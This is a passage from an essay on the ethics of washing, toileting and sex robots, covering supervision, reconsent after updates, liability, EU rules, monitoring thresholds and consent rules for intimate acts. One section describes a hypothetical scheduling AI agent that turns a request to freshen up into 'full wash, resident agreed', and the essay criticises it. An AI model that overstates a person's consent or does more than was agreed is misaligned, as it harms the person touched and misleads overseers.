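*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on the warning would have been responsible for a crash that hardly anyone could have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone." The supervisor absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, but this protects the technology rather than the people using it. On this view, the caregiver beside the washing robot may do more to protect its maker from blame than to protect the man being washed from harm.

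The reply is that a supervisor controls much more than the last half second. The caregiver decides whether the man's skin is fit for washing, sets the maximum pressure and can end the session at any time. If two strokes have already come too close to his groin, she can stop the wash before a third.

Each argument is right about a different decision. She should answer for starting a wash on broken skin or leaving the room, but not for failing to stop a stroke within 0.8 seconds. She couldn't have prevented that error, but the people who designed the robot and her job could have.

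The care home should write down which errors it expects caregivers to catch. It can stage those errors on a mannequin, at unexpected moments, to test whether caregivers notice. If they catch only half of them, the safety case shouldn't assume that supervision prevents that kind of error.

### When an update changes the robot

A man agrees to let a particular robot make particular choices, but both can change overnight with a software update. For example, the update might make the robot press more firmly, or let it roll him onto his side, a task it used to leave to a caregiver.

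If the update makes any of the explanation he heard before the first wash untrue, or adds something he would probably want to know, a caregiver should ask for his consent again before the robot next touches him. Otherwise, she can just tell him about the update.

| Update | Is the explanation still true? | What the caregiver does |
|---|---|---|
| A security fix that doesn't affect movement | Yes | Tells him |
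| A retrained learned policy with the same limits | No, because the test results are for the old version | Gives him the new results and asks again |
| The robot can now roll him onto his side | No, because this is a new act | Explains it and asks about it separately |
| The camera pictures now go to the maker | No | Asks about the pictures separately from the wash |

The home should compare each version with the one he agreed to, not with the previous one. Ten updates that each make the arms 5% faster will together make them 63% faster, even though no single update seems important.

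The man can't always keep the old software. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a hospital may breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it doesn't install necessary updates. If the old version is dangerous, he must choose between the new one and a human caregiver. The home should control when updates install, so that nobody unexpectedly gets a robot that works differently from the one they agreed to.

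In the United States, the FDA can approve some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application for each one. For example, a plan might let the maker of a blood-drawing robot retrain its vein-finding software if the new version passes the same tests as the old one.

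These plans are a sensible way to regulate software that keeps improving, but they settle only whether the regulator needs to review a change, not whether a patient would still agree to the robot. After retraining, the robot could meet every condition in the plan and still touch the man in a way he dislikes. According to Gumbs and colleagues, the EU's medical device rules suit learning software badly because they assume that a device stays the same after certification.

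### When one machine passes a task to another

A robot can also lack valid consent when its software has not changed. Suppose a man tells his care home's scheduling assistant, an AI agent, that he would like to freshen up before his daughter visits. He means his face and hands. The assistant sends the washing robot the instruction "full wash, resident agreed."

Haklidir (2026) argues in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* that consent weakens as tasks pass between machines, because time passes and the later machines lack information about what the person said or why. Each machine may interpret its instructions reasonably, yet together they go beyond what the person meant.

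Haklidir proposes that machines pass on a record of who consented, to which acts, where, for how long and with what exceptions. The record also states whether a machine may pass the permission on, and the default is that it may not. Software then calculates a score, and asks the person again if the score is too high:

score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time elapsed + 0.2 × handovers + 0.2 × ambiguity

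Each item runs from 0 to 1. In one example, a patient agrees that a nursing robot may help with "daily care." Three hours later, after the task has passed through other robots, a bedside robot is about to give the patient medicine. Irreversibility and handovers each count as 0.6, time elapsed as 0.375 and ambiguity as 0.3, so the score is:

0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have gone ahead without asking. The weights, values and threshold are invented to illustrate the method, and the paper reports no experiment or working prototype. The argument that details get lost is convincing, but the paper gives no evidence of how often this happens or whether the score would help.

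The score would not matter for washing anyway, because Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible and requires direct consent for every irreversible act. The washing robot itself would therefore have to ask the man, which is the right result.

The proposal doesn't yet cover withdrawal of consent. If the man tells the scheduling assistant that he has changed his mind, the assistant needs to pass that on to the washing robot immediately. A cautious rule would let the robot accept a refusal relayed by any machine, but accept permission only from him or from someone entitled to decide for him.

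### Who answers for harm

Hashimoto and colleagues divide possible legal liability for surgical AI among the maker, the hospital and the surgeon. The same division works fairly well for washing:

| Who | What they may be liable for | Example from a wash |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective design, poor testing or failure to warn of known limits | It tested the robot only on healthy skin and didn't say so |
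| Hospital or care home | Careless selection, monitoring or maintenance | It left a safety update uninstalled for a month |
| Surgeon or caregiver | Care below the standard of a reasonable professional | She set the pressure ceiling without looking at his skin |

All three may have contributed to the same skin tear. The maker may also use the sales contract to disclaim liability or require the buyer to cover claims, so a care home should check for such clauses before it buys a robot.

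Courts have decided few cases about surgical AI so far. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a faulty tool, and that surgeons generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship." But rejecting the AI's advice may not protect a surgeon either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians who kept to standard care against an AI's advice were no safer from blame if the patient came to harm.

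The captain comparison fits caregivers poorly. A surgeon can usually refuse to use a robot, but a caregiver may have to use whichever robot the care home has bought and watch as many machines as her manager assigns. When the home makes those decisions, it should carry more of the responsibility.

### The rules in the European Union

Three EU laws matter most for a washing robot:

| Law | Main duty | When it applies |
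|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Makers compensate people injured by defective products, including software | To products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers assess and reduce physical hazards | From January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Makers design for human oversight and manage risks | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that supervisors can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and bring it to a safe stop. Those who use the system must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button would not give a caregiver the oversight the article describes if the caregiver had no time to press it.

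These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to the two dates in the table, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A washing robot sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

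The Machinery Regulation deals with physical safety. As Haklidir points out, it requires manufacturers to assess the hazards of people and robots sharing a space, but doesn't require a robot to check that anyone has consented to what it does. A robot could therefore comply fully with the regulation while washing someone who has refused.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe, as long as the maker controls the software. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a robot touches a man after he refuses but causes him no such harm, he would probably have to rely on national law.

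### Monitoring and suspension after release

Trials can miss rare problems, and residents, staff and software all change afterward. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend regular performance audits, a plan for responding to incidents and an oversight committee that includes patients. Gumbs and colleagues call for monitoring that automatically suspends a system when it crosses certain thresholds. Neither proposal gives specific numbers, so each hospital or care home would have to set its own.

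For each wash, the robot should log its software version, the regions it touched and how hard it pressed. It should also log every refusal it detected, how long it took to retreat, and each time a caregiver stepped in. It can't log a refusal it failed to detect, so caregivers have to report those, and someone other than the caregiver should regularly ask residents whether the robot stops when they want it to. If residents have agreed to recordings, the home can also review a random sample of washes.

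Near misses belong in the same records. If a caregiver stops the robot's hand 2 centimeters above a man's groin, the man is unharmed, but the next caregiver may react more slowly to the same error. Staff will hide near misses if their managers punish them for reporting. A sudden drop in reports may therefore mean that staff have stopped reporting, not that the robot has improved.

The home should decide in advance what will reduce the robot's discretion or suspend it. These thresholds are examples:

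| What happens | What the home does |
|---|---|
| The robot touches a refused region or ignores a clear refusal | Suspends all washing by robots with that software until someone finds the cause |
| Caregivers step in twice in a week for the same reason | Has a person approve that choice every time |
| The robot misses several refusals from one resident in a test | Has a caregiver wash that resident by hand |
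| At least 12 of the week's 280 washes cause sore skin | Lowers the pressure ceiling and has caregivers check the skin halfway through |

The last threshold, 12 or more cases of sore skin in a week, is for a home that washes 40 residents a day and accepts sore skin after 2% of washes. If the true rate is 2%, the home has about a 1% chance of reaching the threshold in a given week. If the rate rises to 5%, it has about a 75% chance of reaching it in the first week. But a home that checks every week for a year has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the robot never gets worse. Because of this risk, the threshold reduces the robot's discretion instead of suspending it.

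The software should apply these restrictions automatically where it can, because a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to wait another day. Suspending the robots would leave the home with more than 13 hours of washing by hand each day, so the home needs to arrange extra staff in advance. Lifting a restriction should require approval from a named person who doesn't work for the maker and has seen evidence that the repair worked.

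## Washing, toileting and sex: whether intimate acts need stricter rules

If the washing robot rubs a man's forearm twice by mistake, it wastes a few seconds. If it makes the same mistake at his groin, he may feel humiliated or violated even if it leaves no mark, and no force sensor will detect that. Designers could account for this by increasing H, the harm in the asking rule. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether people want robots for intimate care at all.

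### What people imagine

People who don't need care mostly say they would rather have a human carer. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* (Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra, 2026) analyzed 217 responses and found that participants generally welcomed robots that clean the house or do laundry, but not ones that bathe people. The youngest, aged 18 to 29, objected to robot bathing more than people over 45 did.

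Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, asked 1,273 American adults to imagine living in a nursing home. Half read about a human caregiver and half about a robot. On a scale from 0 to 6, average comfort with receiving help with personal hygiene was 3.93 for the human and 3.37 for the robot. For being brought a glass of water, it was 4.84 and 4.06. The gap between human and robot was smaller for hygiene, although the researchers had expected intimacy to widen it.

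Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort with the human and the robot did not differ significantly. This group was somewhat unusual in that 74% were men, compared with 40% of the whole sample, and the study did not verify that they needed care. When the analysis also allowed reactions to the robot to vary with age and gender, needing care no longer had a statistically significant effect on the difference in comfort between the human and the robot for hygiene. Schönmann and colleagues also cite a study in which people in poorer health preferred a human.

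The clearest difference comes from Hong Kong. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, interviewed 385 people aged 65 and over. They asked them to imagine a robot that did household and care tasks as well as a human. A score of 1 meant "only a human," 3 meant no preference and 5 meant "only a robot":

| Task | Independent (197 people) | Partly dependent (98) | Dependent (90) |
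|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

In the survey, people who needed help tended to prefer a robot for bathing but a human for feeding. This fits the idea that a robot's advantage is that it spares people embarrassment. But the researchers suspect that many dependent participants had too little human help, and someone who prefers a robot to nobody may still prefer a good nurse to a robot. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's preference changed as they became dependent.

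Neither survey had a random sample, and the Hong Kong checklist did not include toileting. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,211 Swiss adults in *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons*, but asked about chores, information, contact with family and companionship rather than washing or toileting.

### What people have tried

There is much less evidence from actual use. A Danish care center installed a robot bathtub, a kind of horizontal shower, in 2011. In *Attitudes to a robot bathtub in Danish elder care*, Beedholm, Frederiksen and colleagues analyzed eight interviews about it. Managers talked mostly about how it was introduced, nursing staff about values, and the older users about how well it worked. According to Schönmann and colleagues, the users didn't reject the bathtub outright but didn't find it useful either.

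The Cornell team tested its bathing arm, *RABBIT* (2024), on 12 people, who rated it highly. Eleven had no mobility limitations, and their average age was 24. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. The test shows that people can find being washed by a robot acceptable, but it doesn't show that someone who needs help washing every day would choose the robot over a nurse.

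Toileting machines are already in use. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* describes the Care Bidet, which detects urine and feces, flushes them away, then rinses and dries the user. The paper's trial measured how the machines affected caregivers. *Comparison of the Physical Care Burden on Formal Caregivers* reports discussions with 73 caregivers and care-facility staff. Of these, 65% favored toileting robots if supportive policies were in place, while 42% complained that the robots added work and were hard to use. Neither figure measures the experience of the people who wear the robots.

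### The case for a robot: nobody has to see

People who rely on relatives or home care for washing often feel ashamed and helpless, according to *A robotic shower system*, a paper on a motorized chair and robotic arm designed to let people shower independently. In interviews for *Informing existing technology acceptance models*, some older people and caregivers imagined that a robot would be less shaming. A man whom a nurse has just cleaned after an accident may worry about what she thinks of him, especially as he will see her again at lunch, but a robot has no opinion of him. A robot may also let him wash when he likes, without having to call someone busy and thank her afterward.

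Most adults wash and use the toilet alone, so for some people, help from a robot may feel closer to ordinary life than help from a nurse. Human care also often falls short of the gentle, attentive ideal. *Not as simple as it seems* reports on 50 bed baths and 50 showers observed in eight nursing homes. Staff failed to clean the genitals properly in over 90% of them, and in every bed bath they failed to change soiled cloths.

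When a robot needs a caregiver in the room to wash a man, he is naked in front of both her and the robot's cameras. *Multimodal Signal Processing and Learning Aspects of Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), a paper on a bathing robot, lists greater privacy among the arguments for such machines, but also acknowledges concern that their sensors could invade it. The caregiver could stand behind a curtain and follow the robot's arms on a screen that shows outlines instead of pictures. She might then miss a wince, so the man would be giving up some safety for privacy. If the robot's record is good enough to make that reasonable, he should decide.

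### The case for a human: washing is part of a relationship

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot provide real care and that substituting them for human contact would be unethical. According to *Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions* (Parviainen and Pirhonen, 2017), Amanda and Noel Sharkey worry that robots might reduce older people's human contact, and that careless use might make older people feel like objects with little control over their lives.

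Parviainen and Pirhonen use the example of a nurse showering a nursing home resident. The resident feels the water and the force of the nurse's hand, and may sense her mood. The nurse notices the resident tremble slightly and adjusts what she is doing. A robot could measure the resident's pulse and skin temperature, but Parviainen and Pirhonen argue that it couldn't understand the situation from the resident's point of view. For a resident with few visitors, the morning wash may be the only time anyone touches them.

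Nurses make a similar case about toileting. Rafferty, Cretaro and colleagues (2024) consulted 22 people, mostly nurses and nursing students, for *Towards human-centered AI and robotics to reduce hospital falls*. The participants saw helping a patient to the bathroom as a chance to check on the patient and encourage recovery. Ten of them designed their own solutions, and none proposed a fully automated robot. Rafferty and colleagues asked hospital staff to watch videos of embarrassing moments and imagine being the patient, but did not interview patients.

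The argument is strongest for people who are lonely or who value the person washing them. It is weaker when the alternative is rushed care, as in the eight nursing homes. Parviainen and Pirhonen accept that human caregivers can also treat residents as mere bodies. They suggest letting a robot do the heavy lifting while a nurse supports and touches the person. That would suit someone who wants company, but not someone who wants to be alone.

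### The case for letting the user decide

Disabled people who campaign for independent living have long argued that independence means deciding how you get help, rather than managing without it. On this view, neither a robot nor a nurse is inherently more dignified, but it is undignified to have someone else choose for you.

There are still few accounts from disabled people about washing robots. One of the closest is *Showering Barriers and Interaction Preferences of Older Adults with Mobility Disabilities*, a study of proposed robotic showerheads. One participant described losing the ability to raise their right arm. Participants weighed how far a showerhead could reach against how familiar and complicated it was. Their physical abilities affected how they wanted to control it, and privacy and sharing the shower with others affected whether they would accept it. These concerns are mostly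 practical, like those of the Danish bathtub users. People who need help washing may find a general verdict on robot care less useful than a machine that can reach their back and follows their instructions.

Letting the user decide offers little guidance when someone cannot decide, and the choice means little if the care home has no staff to wash anyone by hand. But this approach handles the disagreement between the other two views better than either view does, because people's preferences differ. A man might want the robot to wash his groin and his usual caregiver to wash his hair. The home must then address the Sharkeys' worry by continuing to offer human care and making sure that residents who choose the robot still have company.

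Evidence could settle several parts of the dispute. A care home could let residents try the robot and a caregiver for two weeks each, then record which they choose and whether they still choose it three months later. It could also ask them privately about shame, check how clean they are, and count the minutes they spend with other people each day. The Sharkeys' first worry is justified in that home if human contact falls from, say, 60 minutes a day to 40, but not if staff spend the time they save talking with residents. No trial can settle whether it is wrong for a machine without feelings to clean someone who is happy with it, because that depends on what dignity is.

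### Soft robots and private parts

A soft robot is less likely to bruise someone, but Arnold and Scheutz, in *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, warn that softness may also lead people to trust a machine, grow attached to it or, in some cases, squeeze and abuse it. They doubt that carefully programming what the robot says can cancel these effects, because touch may influence people more than they realize.

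They recommend that a soft robot's touch make its purpose clear, and that the robot never seem to enjoy being touched or suffer from it. They compare a good relationship with a robot to one with a familiar tool. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but a washing robot can easily follow the advice, since it can have a padded hand without sighing, purring or squeezing back.

People also seem to apply rules about private body parts to machines. Li, Ju and Reeves (2017), in *Touching a Mechanical Body*, had 31 people take an anatomy lesson from a Nao, the small humanoid used in the Manitoba obedience experiment. It asked them to touch or point to 13 parts of its body while a sensor on their other hand measured skin conductance, which rises with sweat. The average increases, in microsiemens, included:

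| Part of the robot | Pointing | Touching |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Foot | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Buttocks | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Genitals | 0.29 | 0.68 |

For comparison, mental arithmetic raises skin conductance by about 1 microsiemens. Of the 31 people, 26 responded more strongly to touching the less accessible regions than the more accessible ones, even though the robot was plastic all over and had no modeled genitals. Li and colleagues call this response physiological arousal, meaning alertness, and think it came from discomfort. They did not measure sexual arousal. They also acknowledge that hearing a robot ask someone to touch its buttocks may itself be startling.

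In this experiment the person touched the robot, so the results don't show how people react when a robot touches their own private parts. They do suggest that people apply human taboos to robots with a human shape. If a man wants a robot because it is not a person, giving it a face and a body may remove that benefit. But the Portuguese participants tended to prefer human-looking robots, even for intimate care, so designers should offer a choice instead of assuming that everyone wants a plain arm.

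### Consent to sex with a machine

The discussion below covers only adults who can decide for themselves, and excludes robots in the form of children, which participants in surveys by Arnold and Scheutz agreed were inappropriate. Men and women in those surveys differed over many uses of sex robots, but came closer to agreement on using them to help a couple's relationship, for training such as harassment prevention, and in extreme isolation, for instance on a spacecraft.

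Much of the philosophical debate is about whether a robot could consent to sex. Lily Frank and Sven Nyholm (2017) gave reasons for and against thinking that building robots that can consent to sex is conceivable, possible and desirable. The answer depends partly on whether a robot could be conscious or have free will. A related worry is that people who practice on a machine that never refuses may treat other people worse.

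Neither question settles whether the human has consented to what the machine does. Whether or not a robot has an inner life or can itself consent, it needs the person's permission and can violate them by acting without it. The need for consent is easy to overlook because the person usually bought the robot and switched it on. But someone who starts a sexual act may want only that act, and may want it to stop a minute later.

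### Why the robot should not guess

Inferred consent is weakest in sex, partly because a wrong guess does more harm. If that harm, H, is 300 instead of 30 and the nuisance of a question is still 0.1, the robot could skip the question only if it was more than 99.97% sure. Supporting an error rate of 1 in 3,000 with conformal prediction would take at least 2,999 past cases. At one case a day, collecting them would take over eight years, and the person's wishes would have to stay the same throughout.

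Bodily signs are also ambiguous. Fast breathing can come from pleasure, pain or fear, and a person who lies still may be relaxed or may have frozen. A robot also can't tell what someone wants tonight from what they enjoyed last night.

Other people's reactions to a robot's touch can't replace asking the person being touched. In *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) showed 332 people videos of a robot at work. Viewers had more confidence in the robot's skills if it touched a man on the back, but not if it touched a woman. A robot trained on such ratings could learn the viewers' assumptions about gender and nothing about the person in front of it.

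A robot should not treat sexual arousal as permission, because arousal is partly a reflex and people can become aroused during contact they don't want, including sexual assault. A man may get an erection while a nurse washes his groin, and she would be badly wrong to treat it as an invitation. A robot washing him should continue only with the cleaning he agreed to, or stop if he seems embarrassed. A sex robot may ease off when it detects signs of discomfort, but it must never go further because someone seems aroused. Engineers also shouldn't train it to maximize arousal, because it could learn to push people toward acts they hadn't asked for.

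### Five rules for intimate acts

| Rule | Washing and toileting | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit permission | The person agrees to each private region | The person agrees to each act before it begins |
| Narrow scope | Permission to clean the groin covers cleaning only | Permission covers the named act, for that session |
| Immediate withdrawal | The robot retreats safely, and a caregiver finishes only if the person wants | The robot retreats safely and doesn't try to change the person's mind |
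| No escalation by the robot | It never adds a region or exceeds the agreed pressure | It never proposes or begins a new or more intense act |
| Strict limits on recording | It deletes pictures after the wash | Pictures and sound never leave the machine |

The robot may decide on its own to do less than the person agreed to, but never more. It must also never hold anyone in a position they can't get out of.

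A person can give explicit permission in advance instead of each time the robot acts. A man wearing a toileting machine overnight would not want it to wake him to ask whether it may rinse him. He can agree when a caregiver fits the machine, for that night only, and keep a button within reach. This works because the machine has very little discretion. It washes one part of the body in one way, so he knows what he is agreeing to. A two-armed robot that could do many other things while he slept should not get the same permission.

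Consent to a robot also doesn't cover a person who watches through its cameras or steers its arms remotely. The user is then exposed to that person and, during sex, may be having sexual contact with them. The user has to know who the person is and agree separately to their involvement. Anyone else in the room has to agree to being recorded too.

The rule on recording conflicts with the need to investigate accidents. A care home needs to know how hard the robot pressed and whether it stopped, but a list of times it touched a man's groin is itself intimate. The home can keep force readings and refusals in his care record, without pictures, but shouldn't show them to relatives who use its app. A sex robot's log should stay on the machine under the user's control and delete itself after a week unless the user saves it to report an injury. The maker would then learn about fewer faults and might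 take longer to find some dangerous ones, but that seems worth accepting because nobody can take back a leaked recording.

### Are these rules paternalistic?

A competent adult might object that the rules treat him like a child. He knows what he wants, and a robot that names his private parts aloud every morning may embarrass him more than the washing does, especially if his neighbor can hear. During sex, constant questions can spoil the experience, and some people want to be surprised.

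Part of this objection is right, and the rules should accommodate it. The man can have the robot ask with a light instead of speech, and answer by pressing a switch. He can give the robot explicit standing permission to touch his groin, with an end date. A person using a sex robot can approve several acts in advance and let it choose among them, which allows some surprise. They can also add an act midway by asking for it, because the ban on escalation restricts only the robot's initiative.

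The harder case is someone who wants to give up the power to stop the robot. Some adults enjoy sexual role-play in which "no" doesn't mean no, and they agree on another word that means stop. A robot can accept a different word as long as one signal always works, but it should refuse an instruction to ignore every signal. This restricts what some competent adults may choose. The restriction is justified because a person can't foresee a cramp, a panic or a software fault, and a robot's detector may miss a problem that a trusted human partner might notice. If robots became much better at detecting problems, this justification would weaken.

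The rules would become paternalistic if institutions used them to decide who may have a sex life. A care home might ban sexual devices for physically disabled residents to protect them, even though its staff can buy the same devices. A resident who can make his own decisions has the same claim to privacy and sexual choice as anyone else. Caregivers may also refuse to take part, so if he needs help setting up the device, the home should look for someone willing.
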